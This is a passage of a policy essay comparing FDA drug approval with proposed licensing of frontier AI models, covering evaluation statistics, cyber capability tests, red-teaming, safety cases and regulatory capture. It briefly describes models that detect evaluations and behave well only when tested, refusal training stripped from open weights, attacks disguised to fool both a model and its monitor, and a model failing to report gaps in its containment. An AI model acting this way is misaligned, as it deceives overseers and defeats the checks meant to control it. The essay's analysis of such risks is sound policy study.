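A government can control foreign drug companies by controlling its own market. A foreign manufacturer must apply to the FDA to sell to Americans. This control is imperfect, since some American parents brought thalidomide in from abroad. Congress could likewise forbid an unlicensed foreign AI developer to sell access to Americans, but it could not stop someone overseas from using the model to attack an American network. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell expect common international rules to matter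 far more for AI than for medicines. They also warn that strict rules in one country may send laboratories and data centres to another.

The history of drug regulation is more encouraging on this last point. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the American model, rather than the reverse, and that many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two. Drug companies have a strong incentive to meet the standards of countries where they want to sell, but a developer that gives its model away has less to lose by ignoring them.

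### Open-weight models and the limits of recall

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before 3 December, and 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer.

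Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

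For hacking, which is closer to what a licence is meant to prevent, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in the summer of 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap may have stopped shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, 6 to 7 months behind on a different index.

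So if a regulator refused to license a closed model, an open-weight model of similar ability might well appear within about six months, unless its developer was subject to the same law. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to repair their systems. It is not long by the standards of drug regulation, since the 1962 law gives the FDA 180 days to review an application, nearly twice the lag that Raschka found.

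Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model. The safeguards inside the model remain, but they are weak. AISI points out that anyone with the parameters can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, it helped them develop attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the weaknesses from repairs that had not yet reached users.

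The FDA can withdraw a drug when new evidence turns up, but a regulator that licensed the publication of a model's parameters could not recall them, so it would have to get the decision right the first time. It would need to test the model with its safeguards removed and after hostile fine-tuning, and allow for scaffolding not yet invented. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse almost every strong open-weight model.

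That would be a real loss. AISI notes that users can run these models privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. It also notes that some safety research requires access to the parameters. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. A threshold would presumably exempt a model that small, but hospitals and universities want stronger models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

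A refusal would also restrict some developers much more than others. An American licensing law could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it could not do the same to Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is already nearly three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's figures.

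## What a developer would have to prove

A licensing law also needs a standard of evidence. Drug law has a usable one because a clinical trial answers a vague question about a medicine with a number that both the company and the FDA can check. AI developers run many tests, but nobody has agreed on how to decide from the results whether to release a system.

### How a drug trial yields a decision

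In the arthritis tablet example, the company fixes an endpoint before the trial starts, such as the share of patients whose pain has fallen by at least half after twelve weeks. Researchers then randomly assign 1,000 patients to the tablet and 1,000 to a placebo. If 500 improve on the tablet and 400 on the placebo, the tablet has helped about 10 more patients in every 100, and the usual calculation puts the true figure between about 6 and 14. An official may still think that benefit is too small for the risks, but the official and the company can at least argue from the same estimate.

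Because the company named the endpoint in advance, it cannot search the results afterwards for something that happened to improve. The placebo group shows how many patients would have got better anyway. Everyone in the first group took the same compound, so researchers can pool the results, which makes the range narrow. With only 100 patients in each group, the same percentages would be compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit for 24 patients in 100.

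Evidence on safety is messier, because a company can't name in advance every organ a drug might damage. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that reviewers mostly know where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have long measured liver damage and seen what it leads to, including transplants and deaths. A subfield of cancer medicine studies what cancer drugs do to the heart.

### Harms without a known probability

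Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators like these for catastrophic AI risk is perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation. The probability of some of the harms is hard to estimate, a kind of uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Officials can imagine a terrorist group using a model to make a pathogen, but they have no series of past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen.

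Other harms may not have occurred to anyone yet. More capable models could create new routes to harm, and people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave no warning because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators have faced unforeseen harms too. In 1960 hardly anyone thought to check whether a sedative could affect an embryo's limbs. But thalidomide's injuries appeared case by case, so doctors eventually saw the pattern and the manufacturer could stop selling the tablets. Regulators can tolerate much more ignorance about harms that emerge gradually, because they have time to react. The first case of a catastrophic harm could be the disaster that the licence was meant to prevent.

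Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators should not impose the strictest response just because someone can imagine a model ending the world. Regulators would also have to consider how people would probably react to the danger. Carpenter and Ezell don't think the problem is permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

Their objection is strongest against a law that requires proof of safety in general. A law limited to a few severe harms would partly avoid it, but would miss any harm that nobody had listed. A developer would still have to show that the listed harms are rare enough, which is the harder problem.

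### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that each trial of a product has the same probability *p* of causing a certain harm, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The probability that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the risk, we ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely:

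(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So a company that gives a drug to 1,500 people without any cases of liver failure has excluded only risks above 1 in 500. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need 3 million exposures without a case. If one case occurred, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the company would need about 4.7 million exposures. The same rule gives the 265 million miles that Tutt's self-driving car would have to cover without a fatal accident.

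A trial's chance of detecting a harm also depends on who is in it, as thalidomide shows. Merrell's doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 Americans, and about ten children were born with defects as a result, roughly one for every 1,500 to 2,000 patients. A trial of 1,500 typical patients would have had about a 40% chance of finding no cases. But only about 600 of the patients were pregnant, and the rate among them was about 1 in 60. At that rate, a trial of 180 pregnant women would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case, though nobody who knew the danger could ethically run it.

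AI developers can put 3 million test questions to a model far more easily than a drug company can recruit 3 million patients, but they may need a much lower failure rate. A model that answers 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million would fail 100 times a day. That might be acceptable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is safe for AI. If a developer writes 3 million questions by varying 3,000 templates, the results may be little more informative than 3,000 independent trials, which would give a bound of only 1 in 1,000. Random testing also doesn't represent attackers, who try many phrasings, keep one that works and may post it online. A failure that random testing would find once in a million attempts can then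 happen nearly every time someone uses that phrasing.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell listed this as a concern because training might encourage a model to behave well in tests but not afterwards. Rost reports that recent models do detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's parameters and training records doesn't solve the problem. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a patient's liver can't detect that it is in a trial. If a model is careful only when it recognises a test, 3 million clean results show only how it behaves in tests, and another 3 million wouldn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

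A large number of trials without a failure is good evidence about accidental failures in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse or a model that hides what it would do. Most licensing proposals are meant to address those last two dangers.

### Capability tests as surrogate endpoints

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power company, so they test whether it can do something similar in a harmless setting. In drug-trial terms, the ability to cause harm is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the harm itself.

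The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a demanding test of this kind. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security, and the institute planted no weaknesses in it for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a specialist security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

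OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

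Twelve runs are enough to show danger. By the same reasoning as before, 12 successes out of 12 mean that the true success rate in this setting is very probably at least 78%. If the model had failed all 12 times, officials could have concluded only that the rate was below about 22%. At a 22% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting in at least once. A capability test can therefore justify refusing a licence far more easily than granting one.

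The test shows what the model can do when nothing is stopping it, but it doesn't show how often a customer of the public version could break into a defended company. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

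Drug regulators have learned to be careful about inferring that a drug helps patients because it improves a surrogate measure. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 such patients. The full results, published in 1991, showed that the drugs increased deaths even though they improved the surrogate, with 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 among those on the placebo. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, but it withdrew that approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer.

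Surrogates remain common because waiting for deaths takes years. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved on surrogate endpoints, although experts still disagree about whether this is wise. The best protection against being misled is to run some trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome, to see whether the first predicts the second.

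Investigators could check whether test scores predict real harm for some AI dangers but not for others. Companies often suffer real intrusions, so investigators could compare models' scores on simulated networks with how often criminals succeed using those models. Checking a test of biological knowledge the same way would require many real biological attacks. Researchers could instead randomly give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare the groups on a harmless laboratory task. This would supply a control group, but the task would still be a surrogate for real harm.

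Evaluators can also reach different verdicts on the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a set of hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for this model. A regulator would have passed GPT-6 Astra if it had chosen the Elite challenges as its endpoint, but failed it if it had chosen Zero Energy.

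OpenAI has its own endpoint for hacking ability, which it rates as "Critical" if, among other things, a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Officials could argue at length about how many systems count as "many". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and it strengthened its safeguards as a result. The 1962 law similarly counts missing evidence against the company.

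### Tests that wear out

A good drug endpoint, such as death within five years for a heart drug, means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1986, but an AI test stops being informative once most new models pass it. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time they tried. Its chief executive said that staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the same trouble with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's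 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, and the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Measurement has become harder because, by February 2026, the best models could do nearly all of METR's earlier set of tasks, leaving few hard ones to tell strong models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, this result could not have settled whether Opus 4.6 needed one.

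The choice of statistical method also matters. Correcting one modelling mistake cut METR's (2026) estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better for showing how fast models are improving than for showing whether a particular model is above or below a threshold, which is what a licensing decision requires.

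The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislator who set a threshold in hours would probably not know how large a step in ability it represented.

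The scores may also be a poor measure of how models perform in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam partly derived the benchmark figures from a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap even a tenth as large would be a serious problem for a regulator who treated the benchmark as a measure of what models do in practice.

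A test could also understate the danger. A model that fails on its own might still be very useful to a skilled criminal who can correct its mistakes, and an evaluator who gives it poor tools or too little time may underestimate it. A regulator would have to ask how hard the developer had tried to make the model succeed, even though the developer would prefer it to fail.

### Red-teaming and evaluators' access

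OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it anyway, relying on safeguards. Once a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the developer has to prove that the safeguards will work, because it can no longer argue that the model is harmless.

The usual test is red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. This suits the problem better than random sampling because the testers search for weaknesses as real attackers would. But it doesn't produce a failure rate. If twenty specialists find nothing in two weeks, they have shown only that people of their skill would need more effort than that to break in. A licence could still set a minimum level of effort, for example by requiring the safeguards to withstand 2,000 hours of expert attack. The number would be fairly arbitrary, and after release thousands of people might together spend that long trying in a single day.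 Carpenter and Ezell also warn that red teams, like the designers of bank stress tests, tend to look for what they have already imagined.

Outside evaluators' findings depend heavily on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, evaluators can examine everything and train the model further.

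Those probabilities can make a test much more precise. Suppose a model refuses the same dangerous request 1,000 times. From the text alone, an evaluator can conclude only that it complies less than about once in 333 tries. With the probabilities, the evaluator may see directly that the model starts to comply once in 2,000 tries, which is often enough for a patient attacker. An evaluator who can train the model further can remove its refusals and see what it could do without them.

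Evaluators rarely get that much. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually receive limited information and have days rather than weeks to run tests. The UK institute and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days was long enough to demonstrate a spectacular ability, but it would be very short for a search for rare failures. The FDA has 180 days just to review the results of trials that took years.

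Limited access to a model mainly causes false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the deepest level of access when a model represents a step change in ability or when a release decision depends on the results. Under a licensing law, every release decision would depend on them. Developers would object, with some reason, that outsiders could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model, and that their staff would have to supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as secure reading rooms and temporary accounts.

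Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to share its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and other experts cannot check whether METR chose the right one. A regulator could solve part of this problem by receiving the full file in confidence, as the FDA does, but outside scientists would still have to trust the regulator's interpretation.

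### Safety cases and staged release

No single test is enough, so a developer could combine several in a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the main claim might be that customers cannot use it to break into company networks. The developer would argue that the model refuses most such requests and that a separate monitoring program catches most of the rest. Suppose that in tests the model complies with 1 harmful request in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 harmful exchange in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000. But an attacker who disguises the request as routine maintenance might fool both, and the real rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000. A good reviewer would look for such shared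 weaknesses, which separate tests of each safeguard would not reveal.

The claims in a safety case also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. If a developer says it can shut down a running model within a minute, an inspector can time the shutdown. If the developer says it uses its strongest models to look for gaps in the barriers that contain them, the claim is much harder to check, because a model might overlook a gap or fail to report it.

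Safety cases are more flexible than drug law, which spells out the kind of study that counts as "substantial evidence". An AI developer can adapt the argument to a new kind of model without waiting for officials to rewrite their rules. But the developer also chooses what to argue, and a long, well-organised document can make a weak argument look strong. A regulator could reduce this danger by paying a second team to attack the case and requiring the developer to state in advance which results would prove it wrong.

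Staged release adds evidence from actual use. The developer first gives the model to a few trusted customers, then gradually to more, and stops if something goes wrong. This resembles the move from Phase I to Phase III of a drug trial. If 1,000 customers each give the model 100 tasks a day, it completes 3 million tasks in a month, in theory enough to lower the bound to one in a million.

Trusted customers are the people least likely to misuse the model, so a month without incidents among them is little evidence of what criminals would do with it. Some harms would also take longer than a month to appear, just as thalidomide's effects became visible only when the children were born. Staged release is probably most useful for catching accidents, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. It works only while the developer controls access, and publishing the model's parameters ends that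 control.

### Should developers have to prove benefit?

Most licensing proposals would test only for danger. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* argues that regulators must also ask whether an AI system's benefits outweigh its harms, since every system could do some harm. It adds that regulators currently lack clear evidence about the benefits. The memo summarises a discussion among lawyers, doctors, computer scientists, journalists and others, who did not always agree.

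The AI Now Institute wants developers to explain how a system works, what social problem it addresses and what good it does, measured by more than profit and growth. It expects that such a rule could threaten the existence of some products, because researchers often fail to reproduce the results in machine learning papers. The review of older drugs after 1962 also threatened the existence of many products.

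One objection to an efficacy rule for AI is that users can judge usefulness for themselves. Patients often can't tell whether a drug worked, because they might have recovered without it, but a programmer can test a model's code within minutes and cancel the subscription if the code keeps failing. On this view, an efficacy rule would make developers spend months proving what their customers already know.

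This argument is good wherever the user can check the answer, but much of what people want from AI is advice and judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Those staff design evaluations for a living, and a less experienced buyer might have been impressed. Similarly, someone who needs a model's help to understand a medical scan or a contract usually can't tell when the help is bad.

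The argument also assumes that the person who chooses the product bears the consequences. AI Now distinguishes a system's users, meaning those who buy it, from the people it is used on. An employer may be pleased with a program that sorts job applications in an hour, but the qualified applicants it wrongly rejects never see the program and cannot cancel it.

A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that a general-purpose model has no single claim to test. A regulator could not sensibly average its value as a translator, a programmer and a companion. Testing each use separately would never end, and customers would discover many of the best uses only after release. AI Now concedes much of this and would rather apply such reviews to finished applications.

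The 1962 law suggests a way to divide the task, because it requires evidence only for what a company claims. A developer that sells a tutoring program on the promise that children will learn more mathematics might have to show this in a trial comparing them with similar children who don't use it. A developer that promises only a general assistant would have nothing comparable to prove. Some developers would respond by making vaguer claims, as drug companies can. Doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they don't think helps, but AI Now notes that the equivalent checks on AI products are much less developed. Schools and hospitals could provide such a check by buying only products whose makers had proved a specific claim.

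For the most dangerous models, a regulator would need some evidence of benefit even if the law did not require proof of efficacy. The skill that lets GPT-6.2 Astra break into a network can also help the network's owner find its flaws before an attacker does. Officials who look only at the danger have little basis for deciding whether to withhold the model from everyone or let security teams use it. A developer could provide evidence of benefit by running a trial in which security staff at some companies use the model and staff at other companies do not, and counting the serious flaws each group finds and repairs in three months.

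## Who would decide: expertise, capture and the courts

A licensing law needs officials who can judge a developer's evidence, withstand pressure from companies and politicians, and defend a refusal in court. The FDA took decades to build such a staff, and in 2025 its drug centre lost about a fifth of its employees.

### Staff, money and models

The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), the part of the FDA that reviews most medicines, had 6,058 employees at the end of 2024 and 4,888 a year later, according to the FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data*. In the three months to September 2025, 746 people left and six joined. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave* reported that departures still outpaced hiring in early 2026.

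CDER is still far larger than any government body that tests AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has just over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The institute opened in late 2023, so it has tested about a dozen models a year. Developers probably release more frontier models than that, since the institute doesn't test them all.

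The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISSI's operating budget at $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to test properly for catastrophic risks would need $67 million to $155 million a year, on top of $155 million to $275 million in setup costs.

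CDER has about 100 employees for each of the fifty or so new medicines that reach the American market in a typical year, while the British institute has about eight technical staff for each model it tests. The real gap is smaller, because CDER's employees also review generic drugs and monitor medicines already on sale.

An AI regulator might not need thousands of people. If twelve new frontier models appear each year and ten specialists spend six months on each, the regulator needs 60 full-time staff. If each model also gets a monthly update that takes five specialists a week to review, it needs about 15 more, or about 75 in total. The British institute already has more technical staff than that. The annual budget that the Federation of American Scientists proposes is roughly what a drug company might spend on one or two pivotal trials.

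Time and computing power are harder to provide. AI companies don't currently wait six months for outside review, and Britain's institute had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing can also be expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheaper tests may lead officials to underestimate what a model can do. A regulator with a small computing budget might therefore approve a dangerous model after running every test it could afford.

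More money would not give CAISI the power to refuse a release either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out the centre's duties, which include managing voluntary testing agreements with companies. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

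### How the FDA learned to judge drugs

The FDA had few reviewers of its own when Congress extended its authority in 1962, so it had to rely on outside experts, including the panels that reviewed older drugs. Carpenter and Ezell note that its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and trial design. Cancer researchers, especially at the government's National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced its ideas about testing drugs in phases.

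The approval requirement then helped produce more experts. Companies had to hire people who could run trials the FDA would accept, and the agency's reviewers saw every company's results, including the failures. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with organising a field of knowledge through exchanges between its staff, expert panels, patients and drug developers. The agency also turns companies' internal documents into information that doctors can use.

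This history partly answers the objection that nobody in government knows enough to license AI, since nobody in government knew enough about clinical trials in 1962 either. But the FDA learned while drugs were changing fairly slowly, and what a reviewer learned about liver damage in 1970 was still useful in 1990. A reviewer's knowledge of AI may go out of date within a year or two. An agency would need to keep hiring people from the AI companies it would be regulating, which pay far more.

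Expertise is also easier to lose than to build. Two former senior FDA officials, Janet Woodcock and Richard Pazdur, described the agency as strained and short of expertise after the staff cuts (Precision Medicine Online, *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency*). Most drug reviews nevertheless took about as long in 2025 as before (The FDA Group, *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*). That is somewhat reassuring, but review times don't measure how carefully the remaining staff read the files. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

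### Fees in return for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA another way to pay for reviewers. Drug companies pay the agency fees, which it uses mainly to hire reviewers, and in return it commits to goals for review times. The goal is now about ten months for most new drugs and six for those given priority. If the FDA misses the goal, the drug still can't be sold until the agency approves it.

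The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry. The current agreement includes hiring targets through 2027, according to the FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. AI Now accepts that the fees give the agency enough money for its reviews, but objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. In its view, this weakens the agency and gives the industry leverage over it.

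The deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are rare enough that a few cases can change the result. Reviewers may also take longest over the riskiest drugs, which could produce some of the same pattern even if no approval was rushed. The study is a good reason to worry about rushed approvals, but it doesn't show that the fee system as a whole made drugs less safe.

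Fees would be easy to collect from AI developers because they would be small compared with what developers spend on each model. But the regulator would run the risk of depending on a few companies for nearly all the money. If five developers each paid $20 million towards a $100 million budget, one company's decision to stop releasing frontier models would cost the regulator a fifth of its income. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fee in law and making up any shortfall, so that the regulator never had to negotiate with the companies it reviewed.

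### What companies leave unfinished

The FDA has much less influence once a drug is on sale. According to the study that Carpenter and Ezell quote, the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments five years later and had submitted another eight for review. The other 60% were neither fulfilled nor under review.

The FDA's strongest threat against a company that is late with a study is to withdraw the drug's approval, but it can hardly take a useful drug away from patients for that reason, and the company knows this. A regulator of AI would face the same problem once thousands of businesses had built products on a licensed model.

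An AI law could deal with this by making a licence expire, perhaps after a year, unless the developer had finished the promised work. It could also make the developer's next application depend on that work. The second method suits AI better than it suits drugs, because AI developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs. Neither method would help with an open-weight model, which remains available after its licence expires.

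### Capture and reputation

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Thierer and Chilson argued in their R Street Institute article that an agency devoted to one industry is especially likely to be captured, because both the agency and the established companies prefer to avoid disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can also use them to raise their rivals' costs. Thierer and Chilson expected open-source developers to suffer most, and they noted how "chummy" Sam Altman had been with senators at the May 2023 hearing. Neel Guha and colleagues also warned that year that licensing could favour large companies.

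A fixed application cost is a heavier burden on a smaller budget. An application that cost $20 million to prepare would add 2% to a $1 billion budget but 40% to a $50 million one. The AI Now Institute, which generally favours regulation, also calls the FDA a clear example of regulatory hurdles limiting competition. It describes the movement of staff between the agency and drug companies as an endemic problem.

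A licence limited to frontier models would affect small companies less, because few of them can afford to train such a model. It could still harm a company that was about to become a serious competitor. Altman's later opposition to licensing is some evidence against the claim that it mainly benefits the leading companies, since OpenAI could afford an application more easily in 2025 than in 2023. But he may have expected weaker rules when he supported it in 2023.

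In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, Carpenter argues instead that concern for reputation keeps a regulator and its companies honest. In his account, much of the agency's authority comes from its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the public, so its officials have strong reasons to protect that reputation. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide strengthened it for decades. An agency that approved whatever companies submitted would lose the trust that makes its approval valuable, including to the companies.

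Companies have a reputation to protect too. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company's standing with the regulator affects both its chance of approval and how long it expects to wait. A company that hides bad results to get one drug approved might face closer questioning about its later ones.

AI developers would come back to the regulator even more often than drug companies do, which should strengthen this effect. But there are few of them, and each has more power over the regulator. If the FDA refuses a drug, other companies usually sell something for the same disease. If an AI regulator refused a model from one of the two or three leading American developers, the company would argue that the country was falling behind China, and some members of Congress would probably agree. A new agency would also have no reputation to protect, and whether it gained one would depend largely on the officials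 who reviewed its first few applications.

### Pressure from politicians

CAISSI's recent history shows how exposed a small technical office can be. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, as ABC News reported, and officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think access to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

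A statute would help but wouldn't be enough. The FDA has had clear legal powers since 1938 and still has not escaped political turmoil. In May 2026 the acting head of its drug centre, Tracy Beth Høeg, announced on social media that she had been fired (PharmTech, 2026). Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

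Political control is more worrying when the product produces speech. An official who wants to punish a drug company has to find something wrong with its trials, but one reviewing a chatbot could delay its licence because of its answers about elections, abortion or the president, and give safety as the reason. Thierer and Chilson warned in 2023 that compulsory audits of algorithms could lead to this kind of political meddling. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which is an example of what a government might want.

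The best protection is probably to limit the grounds for refusal to a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and to require officials to publish their reasons. Officials could then not refuse a licence for "bias" or "misinformation". But the evidence about weapons would often be secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest refusal from a political one. Courts are therefore important, because a judge can examine secret evidence in private.

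### Is a licence a prior restraint?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule or order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that requiring a licence to release a model would probably count as a prior restraint, but that courts would accept it if the law included certain procedural safeguards. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, so the two authors had reason to hope for this answer.

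The courts would first have to decide whether a model is speech at all, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on this when Mark and Scher wrote. They divide the question into three:

- **Training algorithms.** People write these programs and discuss them with each other, so the First Amendment probably protects them.
- **Parameters.** These are numbers that instruct a machine, and no one can read them as an expression of ideas, so the First Amendment probably does not protect them.
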